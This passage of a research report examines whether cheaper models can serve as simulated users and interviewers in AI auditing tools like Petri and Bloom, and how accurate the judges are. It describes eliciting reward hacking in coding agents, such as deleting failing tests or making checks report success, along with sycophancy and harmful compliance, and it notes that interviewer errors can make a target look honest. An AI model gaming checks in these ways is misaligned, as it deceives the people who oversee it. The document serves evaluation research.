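*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares people's customer-service conversations with those of 31 simulators. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent changes flights or handles returns for a customer, normally played by a model. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks as the simulators, with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

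For each habit they counted, such as the share of messages that contain an accusation, they compared the model's rate M with the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2·min(M, H)/(M + H)

A model scores 100 on a habit if it shows that habit as often as real customers do, and loses points for showing it more or less often. These scores form four components, covering communication style, information sharing, clarification and reaction to errors. A fifth component compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, and a sixth compares the ratings that models and people gave the agent afterwards. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six, on a scale from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

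Zhou and colleagues compared this index with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. A higher rating reliably went with a more lifelike simulated user only in OpenAI's GPT series. The component closest to persistence is reaction to errors, which combines the shares of messages that express frustration, make accusations or change plan.

| Simulator | User-Sim Index | Reaction to errors |
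|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.1 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 88.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.2 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 45.3 |

The smaller or older model reacts to errors better by wide margins in the Qwen, Claude and Gemini families, but the larger model does better just as clearly in the GPT family. Performance does not rise steadily with capability, which fits the view that persistence is a disposition, but the GPT-5.1 result means that small models are not always better interviewers.

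One of the airline tasks shows what these scores measure. The customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent brings up the wrong reservation. The human customer replies "Wrong reservation" twice and refuses to confirm anything. In the customer's role, GPT-4o apologises, asks for help finding the right trip, and then tells the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation.

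But the error-reaction score doesn't measure persistence itself. It counts certain words in all of the customer's messages, and the researchers didn't check whether those messages followed an error. It also gives the most points to models that change plan as often as people do. GPT-4o changed plan in 19.1 per cent of messages and people in 8.4 per cent, so it gets about 61 points on that item. A change of plan can mean giving up, as in the airline example, but a persistent interviewer in Petri should try something else after a refusal. Some of the habits are also so rare that small differences change the score a lot. On one set of tasks, a model that showed emotion in 0.7 per cent of messages instead of 1.3 per cent would lose 30 points on that item.

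The trait seems to belong to the simulator rather than to the agent it faces. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and retested five of the simulators, the error-reaction scores of four stayed within six points of their earlier values, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell by 16.

Most general-purpose simulators made tasks too easy for the agent, which succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The researchers tried to correct this in GPT-5-mini by prompting it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after mistakes. On 50 tasks, its error-reaction score fell from 73.6 to 50.1 and its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6. It was less polite, as intended, but it expressed emotion less often than before and changed plan even less often than people did. A prompt can change these habits without a change in model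 size, but it may not change them in the direction the tester wanted.

A tester can also give the interviewer extra capability by letting it think more. In a pilot, Anthropic tried extended thinking with Claude Sonnet 4 as Petri's interviewer. The audits took two to three times as long and did not find measurably more misaligned behaviour.

### Newer models push back more

The models in these studies are no longer current, and the newest ones are less docile. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, collected moments from real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant challenged something the user had said. She then had models write the user's next message and counted pushback. Pushback includes doubting or disputing the assistant's claim and insisting on one's own position.

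Among users who replied, 20.5 per cent pushed back after a challenge. GPT-6 Luna did so 27.1 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 33.8 per cent. On a smaller set of 200 conversations, half of which contained challenges, the rate was 43.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 13.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. In 21.2 per cent of its replies to a challenge, Luna politely claimed that the assistant had misunderstood it, and restated what it "meant". In a sample of 40 such replies, 19 repeated the same demand in other words.

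These figures are encouraging for a split between Sonnet and Opus, since Sonnet pushed back at least as often as the more expensive model. They are less encouraging for a Haiku-class interviewer. The Claude results are exploratory, though, and another language model did the scoring. The simulators were also continuing a stranger's conversation without an assigned goal like Martin's, so the study shows how they behave when they haven't been told to insist.

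One of those habits is a problem for sycophancy tests. Luna pushed back against 48.8 per cent of challenges that a judge model rated wrong, but only 21.1 per cent of those the judge rated correct. Real users pushed back at similar rates in both cases, 23.8 and 19.3 per cent. When the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken claim, Luna disputed the assistant's position 58.1 per cent of the time, sometimes correcting the claim it was supposed to hold. Real users disputed it 12.2 per cent of the time.

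Martin is wrong about the vending machines and the target's objections are right, so an interviewer that argues hard only when the facts support it will concede to the replies it needs to resist. Huang doesn't measure what the simulators know, but a better-informed interviewer could plausibly be worse at persisting, which would be an unusual argument for using a cheaper one. An instruction to use only what the user had shown reduced the effect of correctness by about a quarter, but it did not make Luna less likely to dispute challenges it had reason to think wrong.

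### When giving up is a lack of ability

Some interviewers stop pursuing the goal because they can't continue, whatever their disposition. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists loss of goal fulfilment over long conversations among the common faults of user simulators. Telling an interviewer to be more determined won't help much if it has lost track of the brief.

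Other interviewer models run out of ideas. Anthropic found that models were not particularly good at inventing strategies, and that Petri works best when a person supplies a specific plan. An interviewer with only one idea will either stop or repeat itself after the target model refuses. If it stops, the transcript looks just like one from an interviewer that lacks persistence.

UserLM shows that the right disposition is not enough without much ability. The 8-billion-parameter version is very good at keeping to its question, but it scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, although its reaction to errors was fairly close to people's, at 80.0. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak results of such specialised models to trouble following instructions for complex roles. Naous and colleagues needed several filters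 to make UserLM's messages usable in longer simulations, including one that discarded word-for-word repetition.

A tester can often tell these cases apart by asking the model what the right move would have been. Suppose Martin gives up at turn 14. The tester gives the transcript up to that point to the same model in a new conversation and asks what a determined Martin would say next. If the model proposes a good message, it had the ability and didn't use it, as we'd expect if the cause were a disposition. If it proposes one only when she shows it just the brief and the last few messages, the length of the conversation was probably the problem. If it can't propose one either way, it lacked ideas. The test is imperfect because the model can infer from the question that leaving was a mistake. But none of the studies above includes even this check, so the third kind of evidence for a disposition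 remains mostly indirect.

The remedies differ in cost. A prompt may be enough for an interviewer that tends to concede, and a reminder of the goal at each turn may help one that loses track of it. If the interviewer can't come up with new approaches, the tester can have a stronger model or a person write several into the seed before the conversation starts. Anthropic found that models were good at turning one human idea into a range of variants. Using a large model for this advance planning costs little, and the cheap model then carries out the plan. This works less well when the next move depends on something nobody foresaw, such as an unusual reply from the target.

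The premise is roughly right about holding on to a goal in ordinary conversation, where training and prompts make a large difference to persistence and model size is a poor predictor of it. The premise is much weaker for finding new approaches and recognising success, which the interviewer also has to do.

### Too much persistence

An interviewer that never gives up spoils the measurement in another way. If one target yields to 5 per cent of attempts and another to 20 per cent, an interviewer with g at zero succeeds within ten attempts in 40 per cent of conversations with the first and 89 per cent with the second. Within a hundred attempts, it succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time with both, so the safer target looks as bad as the other. Simula warns about this effect with interviewers that are too strong.

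Anthropic objects to browbeating because the behaviours of interest matter when they occur spontaneously. If Martin shouts until the target praises his plan, the praise shows that the target gives in to shouting, which is worth knowing but is different from a tendency to flatter. Leading questions cause a similar problem. In tests of whether a target would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, Petri's interviewer sometimes set the target up as an assistant waiting for instructions and then asked, "Are there any authorities that should know?", which instead tested whether the target could take a hint.

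The right amount of persistence depends on whom the interviewer represents. Someone trying to get dangerous help from a model may make a hundred attempts, and an interviewer playing that person should too. Ordinary users give up quickly. Huang selected clear, explicit challenges for her figure of 20.5 per cent, and in a random sample of 50 challenges only 8 to 10 per cent of real users pushed back. A tester who wants to measure how often a target flatters ordinary people therefore needs an interviewer that frequently accepts the first sensible answer, even though such an interviewer would be useless for finding rare failures.

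## How results change when only the interviewer changes

The third premise in the case for splitting the roles is that a cheaper interviewer yields much the same results as a larger one. The most direct test is to change the interviewer while keeping the target, scenarios and judge fixed. Several groups have done this since late 2025. Changing the interviewer made little difference in one comparison, but in another the evaluation found the behaviour with some interviewers and not with others.

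### What the role demands besides persistence

An interviewer as stubborn as Martin can still ruin the conversation by slipping into the target's role. This can happen because the interviewer was trained as an assistant and the conversation contains one. In Anthropic's pilot study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did this about 10 per cent of the time. If that happened to Martin, he would list the risks of vending machines himself, and the target would have nobody to resist.

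The interviewer in Petri also uses tools, for example to roll the conversation back, and must format each call correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro made at least one malformed call in about 30 per cent of conversations.

Faulty tool calls by the interviewer can even make the target look well behaved. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a sycophancy test in which the interviewer, Grok 4.5, wrote its tool calls as ordinary text. The judges had no conversation to read and gave the run the lowest possible score, as if the target had been perfectly honest. The 20 runs in that group averaged 7.4 out of 10, and would have averaged about 7.7 without this one.

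The interviewer also has to keep the results it invents for the target's tool calls consistent. If Martin's bank balance is $12,000 on turn 4 and $3,000 on turn 9, the target has good reason to suspect a test. Complicated software is especially hard to simulate. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that Claude Opus 4.1 was the better interviewer for plain conversation and GPT-5 was better for technical settings such as coding, so the best choice may depend on the scenario.

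The last requirement is that the interviewer reveal information at the right time. In one of Jain and Sandhu's customer-service tests, a simulated customer gave his name and phone number in his first message, even though the test was partly about whether the agent would ask for them. Martin would make the same mistake if he opened by admitting that he wanted praise whatever the facts.

### Four interviewers in Bloom

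Gupta and colleagues gave four interviewer models the same 50 scenarios for each of three quirks. The target was either an ordinary Claude model or a version instructed in its system prompt to display the quirk. Opus 4.1 wrote all the scenarios and judged all the conversations, and the researchers ran each experiment three times.

The altered version was known to have the quirk, so a larger gap between the two versions' scores indicated a better interviewer. Opus 4.1 did best by this measure. On the "increasing pep" quirk, where the target becomes more enthusiastic as the conversation goes on, GPT-5 produced a gap of only about one point on the ten-point scale, while the other interviewers produced gaps of about six.

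A tester who used only GPT-5 as the interviewer would have concluded that the altered model was close to normal. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, so weak general capability probably doesn't explain the result. Gupta and colleagues don't explain it. The quirk appears only when enthusiasm can build during a conversation, and a short, businesslike interviewer might not allow that, but this is a guess.

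Opus 4.1 had an advantage as interviewer because it had written the scenarios itself and a judge running on the same model scored its conversations. Keeping the scenarios and judge fixed is the right way to isolate the interviewer's effect, but Opus 4.1's lead might have been smaller if a different model had written the scenarios or judged the conversations.

### Five interviewers in Petri

The comparison in Anthropic's pilot study is more favorable to cheap interviewers. Its five interviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. GPT-5 seemed better than the rest at testing the Sonnet models, but none of the five was clearly better overall. o4-mini, a small model, kept up with Opus 4.1, which is among the best published evidence that a cheaper model can conduct the conversations.

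But Anthropic compared mean scores for misaligned behaviour in general, across seeds that cover many behaviours. Most of those seeds aren't designed to elicit any particular one. An interviewer that almost always missed one behaviour, as GPT-5 did with increasing pep, could still have a respectable mean.

Which of the five models is the best interviewer also depends on the system prompt. With an earlier version, o4-mini had a clear lead. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more reliable when the researchers revised its prompt and limited it to one tool call per turn, although some of its problems remained. They suspect that every interviewer would do better with a prompt written for it. Swapping only the interviewer therefore compares the models' performance with a prompt that may suit some of them better than others.

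### Two interviewers testing coding agents

Slater and colleagues studied whether interviewers do better with extra material, such as a real codebase to borrow from. Their design also compares two interviewers. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol as a frontier model and Grok 4.5 because it has fewer guardrails. Each tested two coding agents, one running on Grok 4.5 and the other on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller open model. The interviewer had up to 60 turns to plan and carry out each test. Three open models scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged their scores.

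They tested three behaviours. Reward hacking meant making a project's checks report success without doing the work. Sycophancy meant endorsing a faulty code change under pressure from the user, and harmful compliance meant building something harmful because the request looked like part of an ordinary job. The next table gives the mean scores without any extra material, with 20 conversations per cell.

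| Behaviour | Target | GPT-5.6 Sol interviewing | Grok 4.5 interviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| Harmful compliance | DeepSeek V4 Flash | no data (refusals) | 7.73 |
| Harmful compliance | Grok 4.5 | no data (refusals) | 6.47 |

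Grok 4.5 elicited far more reward hacking from both targets than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two interviewers don't overlap. A tester who used only GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported that neither target does much reward hacking. Neither interviewer consistently elicited more sycophancy. Grok 4.5 elicited more when DeepSeek was the target, and GPT-5.6 Sol elicited more when Grok 4.5 was the target, but the intervals overlap in both cases.

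The table has gaps because OpenAI's system flagged GPT-5.6 Sol's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them. This didn't happen when the interviewer had a codebase to work from, perhaps because it no longer had to reason out the harmful scenario from scratch. Testers may therefore be unable to use the more capable model as an interviewer for harmful requests.

Grok 4.5's scenarios were less realistic than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the reward-hacking scores don't necessarily show that Grok 4.5 was the better interviewer. The judges rated the realism of Grok 4.5's scenarios 6.78 and 6.25 out of 10 with the two targets, compared with 8.55 and 8.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. The next table gives the reward-hacking scores again, this time with the extra material.

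| Interviewer and target | Nothing extra | Real codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 |
| Grok 4.5 testing Grok 4.5 | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |

With the codebase, Grok 4.5's scenarios became more realistic (8.27 and 7.48) and its lead in reward hacking disappeared. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have limited the interviewer's inventiveness, or that targets cheat less when the work looks real. If the second explanation is right, GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores may be closer to how these agents behave in ordinary use, and Grok 4.5's high scores may partly reflect toy problems where cheating seems harmless. A higher elicitation rate is better only if the behaviour would also occur outside the test.

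The benchmark transcripts were records of the target's earlier attempts at impossible coding tasks, together with the abstract of the paper that introduced those tasks. Adding them to the brief raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score with Grok 4.5 from 1.70 to 6.12. The one-paragraph abstract alone produced most of the increase, and it made more difference than replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with the other interviewer. It mentions, for instance, that a coding agent may delete failing tests instead of fixing the bug, and interviewers tend to lack concrete ideas like this. But when the researchers switched to another team's five seeds for reward hacking and kept the same judges, the transcripts no longer helped.

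Slater and colleagues recommend trying several interviewers in a pilot. The pilot should avoid two problems in their own comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with medium reasoning effort while Grok 4.5 ran with high, and Grok 4.5 interviewed itself in half of its conversations.

### Seven simulated customers

Jain and Sandhu's benchmark, UserProxyBench, contains the most detailed comparison of price and quality. They used 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family (114 in telecoms, 50 for an airline, 114 in retail and 97 in banking). The agent was always GPT-5.5, while the model playing the customer varied among seven. An automatic check gave the agent a reward of 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it didn't.

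They also graded the customer. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's private instructions into four to eight criteria, such as not revealing an account number before the agent asks for it. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the customer meets every criterion.

This measure is strict because a customer must meet every criterion to count as faithful. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average. If failures were independent, a customer that met each criterion 97 per cent of the time would be faithful in 84 per cent of conversations, and one that met each criterion 91 per cent of the time would be faithful in 58 per cent.

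| Simulated customer | Cost per conversation | User Fidelity Score | Agent's mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4¢ | 0.778 | 0.784 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6¢ | 0.864 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 2.5¢ | 0.612 | 0.779 |
| Gemma 31B | 1.8¢ | 0.845 | 0.737 |
| Gemma 26B | 1.5¢ | 0.759 | 0.720 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.4¢ | 0.599 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.6¢ | 0.752 | 0.720 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost the most and came third for fidelity. Gemma 31B followed its instructions more reliably at about a tenth of the price. Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-5.4 mini were also poor value, because a cheaper model beat each of them. Jain and Sandhu recommend setting a minimum fidelity and buying the cheapest model that reaches it, which would be GPT-4.1 mini for a minimum of 0.75, Gemma 31B for 0.84 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 0.86.

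But a tester who saved money on the customer would probably have reported a less capable agent, as the last column shows. The same agent scored 0.644 with one customer and 0.796 with another, a difference of 15 percentage points. It scored 0.78 to 0.80 with the three most expensive customers and 0.64 to 0.74 with the four cheapest. Even with Gemma 31B, which was both cheap and faithful, the agent scored almost five points lower than with Sonnet 4.6. Each customer attempted each task only once, so chance could account for much of a five-point gap, but not a fifteen-point one.

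Equal scores can also come from different tests, so they are weak evidence that a cheap interviewer can replace an expensive one. On the telecoms tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, although Sonnet was faithful in 47 per cent of conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 74 per cent. The customer's most common fault, revealing information too early (480 times), lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 percentage points on average, while abandoning or changing the goal (134 times) lowered it by 52 points. In 24.4 per cent of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the customer had broken at least one of its instructions. When the agent succeeded with a customer who said too much, it made about one tool call fewer than usual, because the customer had done part of the agent's work.

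The best choice of customer also depends on which faults matter to the tester. If the tester ignores early disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B rises from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B falls from fourth to last. Across the seven models, how well a model avoided early disclosure had almost no correlation (0.07) with how well it followed the other instructions.

The grading has weaknesses, since Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied the criteria, and only one person checked a sample. High fidelity means only that the simulated customer followed its brief, not that it resembled a real person, which is what Zhou and colleagues measured.

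### Why the interviewer matters more in some tasks

Other customer-service studies disagree about how much the simulated user matters. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and tried four models as the customer, with three runs each. The agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8 per cent with GPT-4o, 71.3 per cent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers can't tell whether the gap of almost 9 percentage points between the two Sonnets arose because Sonnet 4.5 is a more capable customer or because its training data included the benchmark's tasks.

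*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. The benchmark has 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as returning a shirt when the user has bought several and the agent has to ask which one. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the paper describes the variation in success rate as minimal: 39.2 per cent when GPT-4.1 played the user, 44.5 per cent with GPT-5 and 41.8 per cent with GPT-5.5.

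The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because one group emphasises the largest difference and the other the standard deviation. The standard deviation between simulated users is 2.2 points in AppWorld-UL, 3.5 in *Lost in Simulation* and 4.9 in UserProxyBench. AppWorld-UL's figure is still low, and with 516 tasks, chance alone could produce a spread of around 2 points, so its three simulated users may not differ at all. All three are also OpenAI models, which leaves less room for differences in training.

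The design of the user model probably explains much of the rest. In AppWorld-UL, the user model has a short list of questions and answers. When the agent asks something, the user model checks whether the question matches one on the list. If so, it gives the answer in its own words, and if not, it deflects with something like "please decide it yourself". It can't raise a new subject or declare the task finished. Chen and colleagues read 312 of the replies and found only four that were wrong.

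The customer in τ-bench has much more freedom. It chooses what to reveal and when, steers the conversation and decides when to end it. An interviewer in Petri has even more, since it also invents the setting and the results of every tool call. That would explain why the differences between interviewers were so much larger in Slater and colleagues' reward-hacking tests. No study has varied the interviewer's freedom while keeping the models the same, so this explanation is an inference from comparing different experiments. If it is right, a tester can make a cheap interviewer safer by leaving less for it to decide, but the interviewer would then be less able to respond to what the target does, which is the reason for using a live one.

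Simulated users can agree with one another and still poorly predict how an agent will perform with people. Seshadri and colleagues picked three tasks that the agent failed in all five runs with GPT-4o playing the customer. With American participants as the customers, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time. On three tasks where it had succeeded in 60 per cent of the simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people. Selection partly explains the first gap, because success rates on tasks chosen for five straight failures will tend to rise when the tasks are run again. It is a poor explanation for the second, because there is no particular reason to expect a 60 per cent success rate to fall.

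### Whether the ranking survives

A tester choosing between targets only needs their ranking to stay the same when the interviewer changes, even if their scores shift. The evidence for this weaker premise is better, though still patchy.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging result. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants, either on maths problems or on a document such as an email or a blog post, and then rated the assistant. They had simulated users repeat the conversations and GPT-4o rate the assistants. They then compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's across 27 groups, one for each assistant at each level of difficulty or with each type of document. They measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

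Most of the leading models were nearly interchangeable as the simulated user. In tutoring, GPT-4o did best of the five models tested, with a correlation of 0.77, and three others reached about 0.73. In document writing, the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.74, followed by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 at about 0.71.

The prompt mattered more. With GPT-4o as the user, adding a profile of the person it was imitating raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. In tutoring, the most useful details were about how the person interacted, such as how much they wrote. GPT-4o's messages to the tutor averaged about 90 words without a profile and 24 with the best one, compared with 16 for people. However, the researchers extracted these profiles from the same conversations the simulator was to repeat, and a tester inventing a user like Martin has no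 such record.

*HAS-Bench* (2026) also supports the weaker premise. It measures how much an agent improves when a simulated person takes part in its task. On 60 tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate rose by 11.7 percentage points when GPT-4.1 also played the person, and by an average of 19.4 points when three other models did. The size of the gain varied a good deal, but every pairing of agent and simulated person showed one.

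In Slater and colleagues' tests without extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored as more sycophantic than Grok 4.5 with both interviewers, by 2.4 points when GPT-5.6 Sol interviewed and 5.1 when Grok 4.5 did. When the interviewers had the codebase, the order reversed with GPT-5.6 Sol interviewing (4.10 for DeepSeek and 5.00 for Grok 4.5) but not with Grok 4.5 interviewing (6.50 and 2.80). The reversal could be chance, because the intervals around 4.10 and 5.00 overlap. Either way, a ranking based on 20 conversations per target may not be stable.

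An interviewer that treats some targets differently from others is a more worrying possibility. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes experiments with deliberately altered simulated users, including some built to show favouritism. The alterations substantially changed certain agents' scores and ranks, but the available diagnostics, which examine the record of each conversation, responded only weakly. An interviewer may preserve the order of the targets if it is equally timid with all of them, but not if it is timid only with some, and a check of its conversations may not reveal the problem.

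### Reasoning effort as a second kind of size

A tester can let the same interviewer reason for longer instead of switching to a larger one. Anthropic tried extended thinking with Sonnet 4 as Petri's interviewer and found no measurable gain. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 4 already reasons enough in its ordinary output, but caution that other models may differ.

In Bloom, by contrast, reasoning effort had the largest effect on rankings of any setting that Gupta and colleagues varied. They measured self-preferential bias in four Claude models at four levels of evaluator effort and used Kendall's W to see how well the four rankings agreed. For m rankings of n targets,

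W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each target's total rank and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every target has the same total. W was 0.38 across the effort levels, compared with 0.63 when the researchers varied the length of the conversation and 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts.

W can look higher than the agreement it represents. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of m rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is only 0.17 for the effort levels. With four targets, W is at least 0.60 whenever the same one always comes last, even if the order of the other three is inconsistent. Gupta and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model at nearly every setting, which could account for almost all of the W values of 0.63 and 0.66. It can't have come last at all four effort levels,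 because W for those is below 0.60.

The researchers saw the rankings of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 change considerably with the evaluator's reasoning effort. But with a p-value of 0.21, unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about a fifth of the time, and four targets are too few to tell a real effect of reasoning from noise. The effort setting also applied to the whole evaluator, including the scenario writer and judge. Since most tests of self-preferential bias last a single turn and leave the interviewer little to do, the change may well have come from another stage.

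Reasoning didn't guarantee a better customer in UserProxyBench either. Qwen3.6-35B, with thinking on, wrote about 7,500 tokens per conversation and scored 0.612 for fidelity, while Gemma 31B, with thinking off, wrote about 460 and scored 0.845. GPT-5.4 mini, set to high reasoning effort, had the lowest fidelity of all, and GPT-4.1 mini, which has no thinking mode, scored 15 percentage points higher. But the most faithful customer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, used its default thinking. None of these comparisons shows what would happen if the same model reasoned more or less.

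### Size, training or prompt

The prompt is the best-supported explanation for the differences between interviewers, because it is the only factor that researchers have changed while keeping the model the same. Adding a profile of the user improved GPT-4o's agreement with people's ratings by about 0.15, and adding an abstract to the brief accounted for most of a rise of more than four points in GPT-5.6 Sol's reward-hacking score.

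Training probably also matters. In Jain and Sandhu's study, the most expensive model playing the customer was less faithful than two cheaper ones, and GPT-5 missed a quirk that other models found easily. General capability explains neither result well, and differences in what the developers trained their models to do explain them better. The effect of training is hard to isolate, though, because models from different developers differ in almost everything, including how well they suit a prompt written for another model. The settings often differ too. Sonnet 4.6 played the customer without extended thinking because the software never passed that setting on, so its third place may understate its ability.

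Few comparisons isolate the effect of model size. The closest is between the two Gemma models, which belong to the same family and both ran without thinking. Gemma 31B uses all of its parameters for every token, while Gemma 26B uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion. The larger model was more faithful (0.845 compared with 0.759), and the difference was greatest on the telecoms tasks (0.781 and 0.588), where the customer has to operate a phone as well as talk. The agent's reward hardly changed (0.737 and 0.720). These results are consistent with size helping more with the technical parts of the role than with the talking, but they come from only one pair of models, which differ in architecture as well as size.

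*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a design that could separate these causes. It varies the size of the simulated user, separately for models trained to imitate users and for models only prompted to play one. It measures how well an assistant performs after practising with the simulator, so its results are about training assistants. An equivalent experiment for evaluations would use several sizes of one model family as the interviewer and keep the prompt, reasoning setting, targets and judge the same. None of the swaps described here does that, so a tester can't use them to predict how far her elicitation rate will fall if she moves from a large interviewer to a small one.

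## Scoring accuracy and how far it depends on capability

The fourth premise in the case for a split is that more capable models score better, so money saved on the interviewer is well spent on a larger judge. This is easier to test than the premises about interviewers, because models and people can all score the same stored transcripts. But a judge can be good at some aspects of scoring and bad at others.

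### Four properties of a judge

- *Discrimination* is a judge's power to score transcripts that show the behaviour above those that do not.
- *Calibration* is agreement between the level of its scores and the level that careful human labels would give.
- *Consistency* is how closely its scores agree when it scores the same transcript again.
- *Freedom from bias towards particular models* means that it applies the same standard to every target.

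Suppose a person has labelled five transcripts from the sycophancy test, and two judges have scored them.

| Transcript | Human label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Judge A scores every transcript two points too low. With the threshold at 7, it marks one transcript as sycophantic, while human labellers marked two. The tester can find the offset with a few labelled transcripts, then remove the error completely by adding two points to every score or lowering the threshold to 5.

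Judge B matches the human average score of 6 and the human count of two sycophantic transcripts, but it wrongly counts transcript 2 and misses transcript 5. Perhaps the target gushed in transcript 2 but listed every risk, while in transcript 5 it wrote the letter that leaves out the missing sites in a sober tone, and the judge scored the tone. No threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to catch transcript 5 also catches transcript 2. The tester could invent a rule that turns an 8 into a 4, but it would fit only these five transcripts.

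Spearman's ρ depends only on rank order, so it is 1 for Judge A and 0.30 for Judge B. Calibration in this narrow sense can partly be fixed by adjusting the scores, but discrimination depends on understanding what happened in the conversation, so a tester might need a larger model for it. Adjustment can't fix every calibration error, because the scale stops at 1. Judge A would have to give a 1 both to a transcript that deserves a 2 and to one that deserves a 3, and no correction could then separate them.

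A judge can be good at telling better work from worse and still give scores that are too high or too low overall. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared models as judges of debate speeches. Those with more than 7 billion parameters generally agreed with people better than smaller ones did, and some agreed with the human annotators as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Yet the strong judges tended to give lower scores than people did.

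### Bloom's judges and human labels

Bloom provides the most relevant comparison for conversational evaluations. Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts, covering 12 behaviours and many kinds of interaction, and had about a dozen models score them. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Most of the others did acceptably. The weakest were o4-mini and OSS 120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. The researchers considered these two less suitable as judges without much more guidance.

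Claude Opus 4.1 ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fits the premise because Opus is the larger model. But the researchers had refined the judge's prompts by fixing mistakes that these two models made, and they name this as a likely reason for the pair's lead over the other models. The sample is also only 40 transcripts. The usual approximation gives 95 per cent intervals of about 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet. Because both models scored the same transcripts, testing the difference directly would be more precise than comparing these intervals, but the sample is still too small to establish the size of the gap.

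The researchers chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than in an ordinary run, where most transcripts may score near the bottom of the scale and the judge has to tell a 2 from a 3.

A correlation can't show whether one scorer rates consistently higher than the other, so the researchers also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most often in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one rated a transcript low and the other high, the researchers found no systematic error. These disagreements involved jargon-heavy transcripts and behaviours that could be interpreted in more than one way. The agreement at the extremes is reassuring, but Bloom's elicitation rate counts scores of 7 or more, so it depends on separating medium scores from high ones, where agreement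 was weaker.

### Scoring the same transcript again

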